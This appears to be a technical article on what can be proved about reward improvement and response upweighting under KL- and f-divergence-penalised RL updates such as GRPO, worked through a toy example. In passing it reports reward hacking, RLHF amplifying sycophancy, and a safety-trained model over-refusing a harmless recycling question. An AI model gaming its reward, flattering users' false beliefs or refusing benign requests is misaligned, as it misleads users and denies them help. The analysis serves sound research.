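# What can be proved about reward improvement and the upweighting of good responses after a policy update

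## Policy updates and the promises a theorem can make about them

Reinforcement learning is the stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a procedure scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to make chat models helpful and safe, and to make reasoning models better at mathematics and code. The usual methods also discourage large changes to the model, most often by penalising its distance from an earlier version.

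A growing number of theorems describe what a single policy update does to a model. Some show that good responses become more probable, and others show that the average score rises. These two kinds of result are easy to confuse, but they compare different things and rest on different assumptions.

### Policies and expected reward

A prompt $x$ is the text a user supplies, and a response $y$ is everything the model writes back, including any reasoning before the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) treats a language model as a policy, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The model answers a prompt by drawing a response at random from this distribution. Real models build the distribution token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), but many of the theorems treat the whole response as a single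 choice.

An update involves up to three policies. The new policy is the one the optimiser is looking for. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training starts, and the penalty measures distance from it. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the samples for the current update. It is the same as the reference policy at the first step and moves away from it afterwards.

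In large training systems, the old policy can lag well behind the one being trained. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Yifan Zhang, 2026) describes workers that keep generating with the last checkpoint they received while the learner moves on, and inference software whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's even when the weights are identical. Its method drops the fixed reference and penalises distance from the policy that produced the data. Policy mirror descent, the subject of *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), likewise reweights the previous policy. The choice of policy in the penalty affects what can be proved, because a theorem about an update most naturally compares the result with that policy.

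A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores a response. The expected reward of a policy is the average over its own responses to one prompt,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Averaging over prompts is a separate step, and it can hide losses on individual prompts.

A toy case will serve throughout. One prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
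| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

The reference policy's expected reward is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.38$. Response B matters most here because its reward is above this average but below the highest.

### Where the reward comes from

Some rewards come from a program that checks the response. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds: matching a final answer against a known solution, running generated code against tests, and checking constraints such as output format. These rewards are usually 0 or 1, in which case the expected reward is the success rate. Tong Zhang's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, use the example prompt "Solve 2x + 5 = 17", where the verifier gives 1 to a response that ends in 6 and 0 to one that ends in 7.

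Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such checker, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to score preferred responses higher. They then train the policy against the reward model's scores. According to Tong Zhang's slides, the main risk with a reward model is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The main risk with a verifier is that it can be incomplete, since it typically checks only the outcome, not the steps that led to it.

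### Measuring distance between policies

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, in that swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value.

KL belongs to a larger family. An f-divergence takes a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, applies it to the ratio of the two probabilities, and averages under the second distribution:

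$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right).$$

The choice $f(t) = t \ln t$ gives back $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Reverse KL, which is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, has $f(t) = -\ln t$, and Pearson's chi-squared divergence has $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. (This formula assumes that $Q$ gives positive probability to every response $P$ can produce; an extra term covers the other cases.)

The divergences in this family give different values for the same policy change. In the toy case, let $P$ be a policy that always answers C, and let $Q$ be the reference. The KL divergence is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ and the Pearson divergence is 4. Reverse KL is infinite because $P$ gives zero probability to two responses that $Q$ can produce, and $-\ln t$ goes to infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

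Many reinforcement-learning papers use "reverse KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new policy. In the convention above, this is plain KL with $P = \pi$.

### Two objectives

The KL-penalised objective subtracts the distance from the expected reward:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the usual reason for this penalty is that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the region covered by the reward model's training data. The maximiser of the penalised objective has a closed form, an exponential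 reweighting of the reference policy.

The other objective comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt from the old policy and grades each against the rest of the group. The grade is the advantage, a reward standardised by the old policy's mean and standard deviation:

$$A(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_{\text{old}}(x)}{\sigma_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

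If the old policy is still the reference, the standard deviation in the toy case is about 0.404, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.94, 0.54 and 1.53. With 0/1 rewards, standardisation gives correct responses a larger advantage when they are rarer. If the old policy succeeds one time in ten, a correct response has advantage 3 and a wrong one −1/3.

Without clipping, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, A(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

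The ratio in front of the advantage is an importance weight. It corrects for sampling from the old policy, so the first term equals the average advantage of responses drawn from the new policy.

Working implementations differ from this formula by clipping the ratio, commonly to $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$, so that no single sample can push the policy very far. Mroueh analyses the unclipped version and names this as the main limitation of his work. He also adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero when every response to a prompt scores the same. He maximises over all probability distributions instead of over network parameters, which assumes that the network can represent any policy. An update like this, with no sampling error and no limit on what the network can represent, is called an exact update, and most of the clean theorems concern updates of this kind.

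### Six promises

Theorems about updates offer guarantees of six kinds.

| Promise | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Order preservation | The ratio of new to reference probability never falls as reward rises |
| Above-average upweighting | Every response with above-average reward gains probability; every one below average loses it |
| Gain over the reference | The new policy's expected reward exceeds the reference policy's |
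| Gain at every step | Each policy's expected reward exceeds that of the policy just before it |
| Gain in the objective | The penalised objective, or whatever loss the optimiser works on, improves |
| Gain in the goal | The quality that the reward stands for improves |

An exact update typically multiplies each reference probability by a factor, the weight function, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The update is order-preserving if the weight never falls as reward rises. This condition constrains only the ratios of new to old probabilities, so a worse response can still end up the most likely. For example, an update that moves the toy policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.31, 0.24) has ratios 0.90, 1.03 and 1.20, which are in the right order, but the worthless response A is still the most likely. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing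 and Song, 2026) proves separate results about the ratios and the probabilities for a method that learns from ranked lists of responses. At the optimum, the log ratios follow the true ranking, but the probabilities are guaranteed to follow it only if $\beta$ is small enough for the training signal to outweigh any higher probability the reference policy gives to worse responses.

Upweighting every above-average response and preserving the reward order are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose an update moves the toy policy to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The ratios are 0.2, 0.67 and 3.5, so they still increase with reward, but B falls from 0.3 to 0.2 despite its above-average reward because C gains so much probability. A move to (0.4, 0.39, 0.21) instead raises both B and C, but B's ratio is 1.3 and C's is only 1.05, even though C has the higher reward.

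The literature blurs the distinction between preserving the order of responses and raising the probability of good ones. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) calls an update alignment-consistent when its weight never falls as a response becomes more typical of the desirable distribution relative to the undesirable one. It then says GRPO is alignment-consistent in the sense that above-average responses gain likelihood and below-average ones lose it. But the formula it proves for GRPO gives a weight that rises with reward, which only preserves order. After rescaling, a modestly good response can still have less probability than before. Also, after the first step, GRPO computes its average under the old policy while the weight multiplies the reference policy, so "above average" and "gains probability" are relative to different policies.

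Gain over the reference follows from above-average upweighting when both use the reference as their starting point. Write $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy's expected reward. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\big(r(y) - \mu_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

and if good responses gain and bad ones lose, no term in the sum is negative. Order preservation is enough as well, unless the weight or the reward is constant. But a higher average tells us little about individual responses. A move to (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) lifts expected reward from 0.38 to 0.45 while B loses probability, and proportionally more of it than A does.

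Most proofs of improvement compare the trained policy with the reference policy and do not guarantee steady progress during training. Mroueh proves that, for a prompt the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, any success rate at which exact GRPO can settle is higher than the reference policy's. The success rate may still fall along the way. When he trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the success rate on some individual prompts oscillated between checkpoints. Haldar, Mei and colleagues prove the same kind of comparison for GRPO, and they prove improvement at every step only for f-GRPO, their own family of losses, under an extra condition.

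### When the objective rises and the reward does not

An optimiser that works properly improves its own objective, so this is the cheapest promise of the six. Yifan Zhang restates a classical identity that shows what it is worth. For every policy,

$$J_\beta(\pi) = c - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the objective and $c$ does not depend on $\pi$. Raising the objective therefore means moving closer to $\pi^*$, a compromise between reward and distance, and a policy can approach a compromise from either side. Set $\beta = 1$ in the toy case and start from the policy that always answers C. Its expected reward is 1 and its penalty 1.61, so the objective stands at −0.61. Going all the way back to the reference raises the objective to 0.38 and cuts the reward from 1 to 0.38.

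The penalty is zero at the reference policy, so an update that starts there and raises the objective must also raise the expected reward. Once training has moved the policy away from the reference, raising the objective no longer guarantees a higher expected reward.

Another gap is specific to GRPO. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) states that the aim is to raise expected reward, but the method optimises expected advantage. For a single prompt, the two rise and fall together. Across prompts they can move in opposite directions, because each prompt's change in reward is divided by that prompt's own standard deviation. Suppose one prompt has a success rate of 1% and another has 50%. A gain of 5 percentage points on the harder prompt adds about 0.50 to the total advantage, and a loss of 20 points on the easier one subtracts 0.40, so the total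 advantage rises while average success falls. An exact update would not trade one prompt for the other, since it can treat each separately, but an update to a network whose parameters serve all prompts might.

Stale data widens the gap further. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that assign credit to individual tokens estimate each token's value from how the old policy would have finished the response. In the survival game Crafter, one of the paper's test environments, gathering a resource has little value under an old policy that rarely uses it, but much more under a new policy that does. Improving the surrogate on the old policy's trajectories can therefore fail to improve reward on the new policy's trajectories. The paper's training curves record reward under the old policy, and separate evaluations of the new policy revealed deterioration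 that those curves could hide.

### When the reward rises and the goal does not

The guarantees about expected reward all concern the function $r$ that the optimiser receives. Verifiable rewards bring that function closer to what developers want, but the two can still differ. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models hacked even programmatic constraint checks when the KL penalty was weak.

The distance is larger with learned rewards. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes that a policy with billions of parameters can quickly find shortcuts in a reward model, so that its measured performance rises while its true performance falls. In an example from safety training, Haldar, Mei and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model built from human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained model refused to produce fake credit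 card numbers, as intended, but it also refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. A theorem about expected reward could still hold for such a run, with the reward model's scores as $r$.

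## The exact update under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective is expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and an explicit formula gives the policy that maximises it. A short proof from this formula shows that the exact update multiplies the probability of a higher-reward response by a larger factor, and that it raises expected reward above the reference policy's. The formula also shows that the update can make a response with above-average reward less likely.

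### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here the weight function is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and the normalising constant $Z$ is its average under the reference policy. The weight rises with reward, so the update is order-preserving.

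The proof of optimality needs no calculus. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Now take any policy $\pi$, average both sides over its responses, and subtract the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference probabilities cancel, which gives the identity from the previous section with its constant filled in:

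$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The divergence is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the last term the regret, which is how far a policy's objective value falls below the maximum.

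The argument requires $Z$ to be finite, which is always true if rewards have an upper limit. A response with zero reference probability still has zero probability after the update, however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the updated policy, because the extra factor also appears in $Z$ and cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.

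The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s. In his account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the weights of A, B and C are 1, 1.82 and 2.72, and their average $Z$ is 1.59. With $\beta = 0.2$ the weights are 1, 20.1 and 148.4, and $Z$ is 36.2.

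| | Reference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0) | 0.500 | 0.314 | 0.014 |
| Probability of B (reward 0.6) | 0.300 | 0.344 | 0.166 |
| Probability of C (reward 1) | 0.200 | 0.342 | 0.820 |
| Expected reward | 0.380 | 0.548 | 0.920 |
| Variance of reward | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| $\beta \log Z$ | – | 0.464 | 0.718 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | – | 0.084 | 1.009 |
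| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$ | – | 0.084 | 1.689 |

Expected reward rises in both cases. B gains probability under the stronger penalty and loses almost half of it under the weaker one.

### Why expected reward rises

The rise in expected reward does not depend on the exponential. Let $w(y) \geq 0$ be any weight function whose average under the reference policy is positive, and let $\pi_w$ be the policy that results from multiplying by $w$ and rescaling. Its expected reward is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r w] / \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward gives the covariance identity

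$$J(\pi_w) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the covariance is 0.267 and the average weight is 1.590, so the gain is 0.168, which matches the table.

It remains to show that the covariance is positive when the weight increases with reward. Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the reference policy. Expanding the product below shows that

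$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))(w(y) - w(y'))\big].$$

If the weight never falls as reward rises, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the average cannot be negative. The average is zero only if the reward or the weight is constant over the responses that the reference policy can produce. Otherwise, the weighting raises expected reward. Haldar and colleagues prove this lemma in their f-GRPO paper and base their reward-improvement theorem on it.

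A weight that increases with reward is sufficient for the average reward to rise, but not necessary. The average rises exactly when the covariance between weight and reward is positive. The earlier move to (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) has positive covariance even though its weights, 0.90, 0.83 and 1.50, are out of order.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same identity for any bounded property of a response, such as whether it agrees with a false belief the user has expressed. The exact update makes the property more common exactly when the property has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. This holds whether or not developers want the property, which matters when the reward is only a proxy.

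### How large the gain is

The covariance identity gives the size of the gain, but two other formulas make it easier to interpret. For the first, write $s = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $s$ means a weaker penalty, and let $\pi_s$ be the optimum at that setting, with expected reward $\mu_s$. Differentiating the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

$$\frac{d}{ds} \log \pi_s(y) = r(y) - \mu_s.$$

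Each response's log probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average. Multiplying by $\pi_s(y)\, r(y)$ and adding up over responses then gives

$$\frac{d\mu_s}{ds} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(r).$$

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the rate of change of any bounded property is its covariance with reward. (Their $\beta$ is this section's $1/\beta$.)

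A variance cannot be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the optimum's expected reward. The total gain over the reference is the integral of the variance from $s = 0$ to $1/\beta$. When the penalty is strong, the reference policy's variance divided by $\beta$ approximates this gain well. In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, this estimate is 0.164, close to the true 0.168. At $\beta = 0.2$ the estimate is 0.818, which would raise expected reward to about 1.2 even though no response scores above 1. The true gain is 0.540, because the variance shrinks as probability concentrates on C.

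With 0/1 rewards and a success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so prompts that the model solves about half the time improve fastest. The exact update multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, this raises the success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

The second formula expresses the gain as a distance. Evaluate the identity for $J_\beta$ at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero, and then at the optimum:

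$$\mu_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*), \qquad \mu^* = \beta \log Z + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of $\pi^*$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\mu^* - \mu_{\text{ref}} = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big].$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ the two divergences are 1.009 and 1.689, and a fifth of their sum is 0.540, which matches the gain in expected reward. The formula proves again that the exact update raises expected reward, since both divergences are positive whenever the policy changes. It also implies that, at a given $\beta$, an exact update that barely changes the policy can raise expected reward only slightly.

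### Which responses gain probability

An individual response gains probability when its weight exceeds the average weight, that is, when $e^{r(y)/\beta} > Z$. In terms of reward, the condition is

$$r(y) > \beta \log Z.$$

Above-average upweighting would require every response with reward above the old mean to also be above this threshold. But $\beta \log Z$ lies strictly between the old mean and the new one unless the reward is constant, by the two equations for $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu^*$. So a response below the old mean always loses probability, and a response above the new mean always gains. A response between the two means is above average, but it can gain or lose probability.

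In the toy case, B has a reward of 0.6, and the reference mean is 0.38. At $\beta = 1$ the threshold is 0.464, and B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.344. At $\beta = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.718, and B's probability falls to 0.166, even though its reward is well above the reference mean and expected reward rises from 0.38 to 0.92. In both cases, responses with higher rewards get larger weights. At $\beta = 0.2$, B's weight of 20.1 is much larger than A's weight of 1 but below the average of 36.2, because C's weight raises that average.

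The threshold changes smoothly with the penalty. When $\beta$ is large, it is roughly the mean reward plus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of reward under the reference policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the threshold approaches the highest available reward, until only the best responses gain probability. The derivative of $\log \pi_s(y)$ shows that, as $\beta$ decreases, B gains probability as long as the current average reward is below 0.6. Its probability rises from 0.300 to a peak of 0.347 when $\beta$ is about 0.76, then declines, dropping below 0.300 once $\beta$ is below about 0.36.

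Shapira and colleagues construct a similar reversal for groups of responses. Suppose every response that agrees with the user's mistake scores 1, while responses that correct it usually score 0 but occasionally much higher. For illustration, suppose one correction in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average only 0.2, and agreement becomes more common under a strong penalty. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.46, the rare high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to make agreement less common. Whether a group gains depends on its average weight, which depends heavily on its best responses, so its average reward alone is not enough to predict the change.

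Estimating $Z$ is difficult in practice, because a trainer sees only a handful of responses per prompt and a rare high-reward response can dominate the sum. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* studies a shortcut used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The trainer fits each response's log probability ratio to a target, and the shortcut replaces $\beta \log Z$ in the exact target with the mean reward $\mu$. The resulting target, $(r(y) - \mu)/\beta$, is positive exactly when the reward is above the mean, so the shortcut seems at first to restore the upweighting of above-average responses.

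No policy can meet all of these targets, because the resulting probabilities would add up to more than one. The paper derives the policy that fits them best. That policy raises a response's probability when its reward exceeds a threshold, which is still above the mean reward but no higher than $\beta \log Z$. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is about 0.53 instead of 0.718. With this shortcut, the probability of B, a good but not excellent response, rises to about 0.37, but expected reward reaches only 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the exact update.

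### GRPO and above-average responses

GRPO uses the advantage in place of the reward. Subtracting the mean does not change the optimum, and dividing by $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $\sigma_{\text{old}}$. An exact GRPO update under a plain KL penalty is therefore the exponential update with $\beta\sigma_{\text{old}}$ in place of $\beta$.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, can make the penalty much weaker than $\beta$ suggests. Suppose the reference policy is also the old policy and has a 1% success rate on a prompt, so the standard deviation is about 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the exact GRPO update raises the success rate to more than 99%, while the update on raw rewards raises it only to 2.7%.

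Haldar and colleagues derive the same exponential form, so we can use the threshold to check their remark that GRPO raises the probability of above-average responses and lowers that of below-average ones. At the first step, when the old policy is still the reference, they are right about below-average responses, because the threshold is never below the mean. Their claim about above-average responses fails in the toy case. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper's training runs, the effective coefficient is about 0.04 and the threshold is 0.935. An exact update then cuts B's probability from 0.3 to less than 0.0001, even though B has a positive advantage of 0.54.

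The paper's conclusion does hold in two situations. The first is when only two reward levels exist. The threshold then lies between them, so every response at the higher level gains probability and every response at the lower level loses it. The paper's mathematics experiments meet this condition because they score each answer as right or wrong. Its safety experiments used a reward model with graded scores, so the two-level argument does not apply to them.

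The conclusion also holds for infinitesimal steps, because each response's log probability initially changes at a rate proportional to its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean. This is probably the intuition behind the remark. But the mean rises during training, so a response that began above average can fall below it and start to lose probability. Over many small steps, such a response can become less likely than it was at the start.

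The exponential formula also depends on how the trainer computes the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the original GRPO estimates the KL penalty from the old policy's samples. The estimate has the right average when the new and old policies coincide, but its gradient is wrong even then. At a policy where training has settled, that gradient matches the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which swaps $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training therefore settles at a different policy from the one given by the exponential formula, which applies only if the trainer penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ directly.

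### When the old policy already scores higher

All of these gains are relative to the reference policy. If the old policy has already moved away from the reference, the exact update can lower expected reward.

Suppose earlier training with $\beta = 0.2$ produced the toy policy with expected reward 0.920, and the trainer now sets $\beta = 1$ while keeping the original reference. The exact update lowers expected reward from 0.920 to 0.548. The objective still rises, from $0.920 - 1.009 = -0.089$ to 0.464, because the penalty falls by more than the reward does. By the identity for $J_\beta$, this rise of 0.553 equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi^*)$.

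An identity that Dymetman proves for arbitrary starting distributions shows exactly when this happens. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$\mu^* - \mu_{\text{old}} = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \| \pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

If the old policy is the reference, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for the gain over the reference. Otherwise, expected reward falls whenever the old policy's divergence from the reference exceeds the sum of the other two terms. In the example, it falls by $1.009 - (0.084 + 0.553) = 0.372$.

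Policy mirror descent avoids this problem by replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the old policy in every formula above, so an exact update cannot produce a policy that scores below the old one.

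## Updates under other divergence penalties

The exponential weights in the last section come from the KL penalty, and penalising a different f-divergence gives a different weight function. Expected reward still rises for every convex $f$, except in some cases where the policy doesn't move, but the choice of $f$ determines which responses gain probability. The choice also matters to people who intend to use KL, because the penalty in common GRPO code does not act like $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

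### The general solution

The objective is now $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Write $t(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Both terms then become averages under the reference policy:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[t(y)\,r(y) - \beta f(t(y))\big].$$

The ratios have to average to 1 under the reference policy. To handle this, subtract a constant $\lambda$ from every reward and choose each ratio separately to maximise $t(r-\lambda) - \beta f(t)$. The subtraction costs every policy the same amount, so if some $\lambda$ makes the separately chosen ratios average to 1, no other policy can do better. For a smooth, strictly convex $f$, each maximum lies where $f'(t) = (r-\lambda)/\beta$, which gives

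$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

If $(r-\lambda)/\beta$ is below the slope of $f$ at zero, the best ratio is zero, so the new policy gives the response no probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) proves the formula with this cut-off and shows that $\lambda$ is unique. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cut-off by requiring that $f'$ be undefined at zero, which rules out Pearson's divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that under mild conditions, which some non-convex $f$ also meet, every response keeps some probability exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to $-\infty$ as $t$ approaches zero. KL meets this condition because its slope is $\ln t + 1$, but Pearson's divergence does not,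 because its slope at zero is $-2$.

The slope of a convex function never decreases, and neither does the slope's inverse function. So a response with a higher reward never gets a smaller ratio, and the update is order-preserving. By the covariance identity, expected reward cannot drop below the reference policy's.

Expected reward rises whenever the rewards differ if $f$ is differentiable at 1, but it may not rise if $f$ has a kink there. For example, under total variation distance, with $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$, the penalty is $\beta$ for each unit of probability moved from one response to another. The optimum therefore moves all the probability from every response whose reward is more than $\beta$ below the best to the best response. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, all of A's probability moves to C and B stays at exactly 0.3. With $\beta$ above 1, nothing moves.

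### Pearson's divergence and the average response

For $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ the slope is $2(t-1)$, so the ratio is $1 + (r-\lambda)/2\beta$ as long as this is not negative. Since the ratios average to 1, $\lambda$ must equal the reference policy's mean reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1 + \frac{r(y) - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{2\beta}\right].$$

The bracket exceeds 1 only when the reward is above the mean, and always does so then, so the update upweights responses with above-average reward. The gain in expected reward is exactly the variance of reward under the reference policy divided by $2\beta$.

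In the toy case at $\beta = 0.2$, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.05, 1.55 and 2.55. B rises from 0.3 to 0.465, whereas the KL penalty lowered it to 0.166. Part of this difference comes from scale, because Pearson's divergence is about twice as large as KL near the reference policy. KL with $\beta = 0.4$ is therefore a fairer comparison, and it also raises B, but only to 0.314.

The formula fails when the penalty is weak enough for a ratio to reach zero, which happens at $\beta = 0.19$ in the toy case. Below that, A's probability stays at zero and $\lambda$ rises to $0.76 - 2\beta$. B's probability drops below 0.3 once $\beta$ is under 0.08, and reaches zero at $\beta = 0.04$. So even with Pearson's divergence, above-average responses are guaranteed to be upweighted only when the penalty is strong enough.

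### Where the threshold lies

For any $f$ that is differentiable and strictly convex around 1, a response gains probability when its reward exceeds $\tau = \lambda + \beta f'(1)$. Whether this threshold is above or below the mean reward depends on the curvature of $f'$.

To see why, shift $f$ by a multiple of $t-1$ so that $f'(1) = 0$. This leaves the divergence unchanged, and $\tau$ is now the same as $\lambda$. Let $h$ be the inverse of $f'$, extended by zero where the cut-off applies, so that $h(0) = 1$. If $f'$ bends downwards, as a logarithm does, then $h$ bends upwards, and Jensen's inequality gives

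$$1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[h\!\left(\frac{r-\tau}{\beta}\right)\right] \;\geq\; h\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}-\tau}{\beta}\right).$$

Since $h$ never decreases and $h(0) = 1$, the threshold cannot be below the mean. If $f'$ is linear, the threshold equals the mean. If $f'$ is convex and no response reaches the cut-off, the inequality reverses and the threshold is at or below the mean, so some below-average responses can gain probability.

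The power divergences in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* cover all these cases with one parameter $\alpha$, including KL as the limit at $\alpha = 1$ and half of Pearson's divergence at $\alpha = 2$. Their ratio is $[1 + (\alpha-1)(r-\tau)/\beta]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold in the toy case is about 0.305, so a rare response with reward 0.35 would gain probability even though its reward is below the mean of 0.38.

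The table compares four penalties at $\beta = 0.2$. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work used the sum of KL and Pearson's divergence to stop policies from exploiting reward-model errors.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Expected reward | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.014 | 0.166 | 0.820 | 0.920 | 0.718 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ | 0.095 | 0.133 | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
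| Pearson | 0.025 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.789 | 0.380 |
| KL plus Pearson | 0.197 | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.647 | 0.428 |

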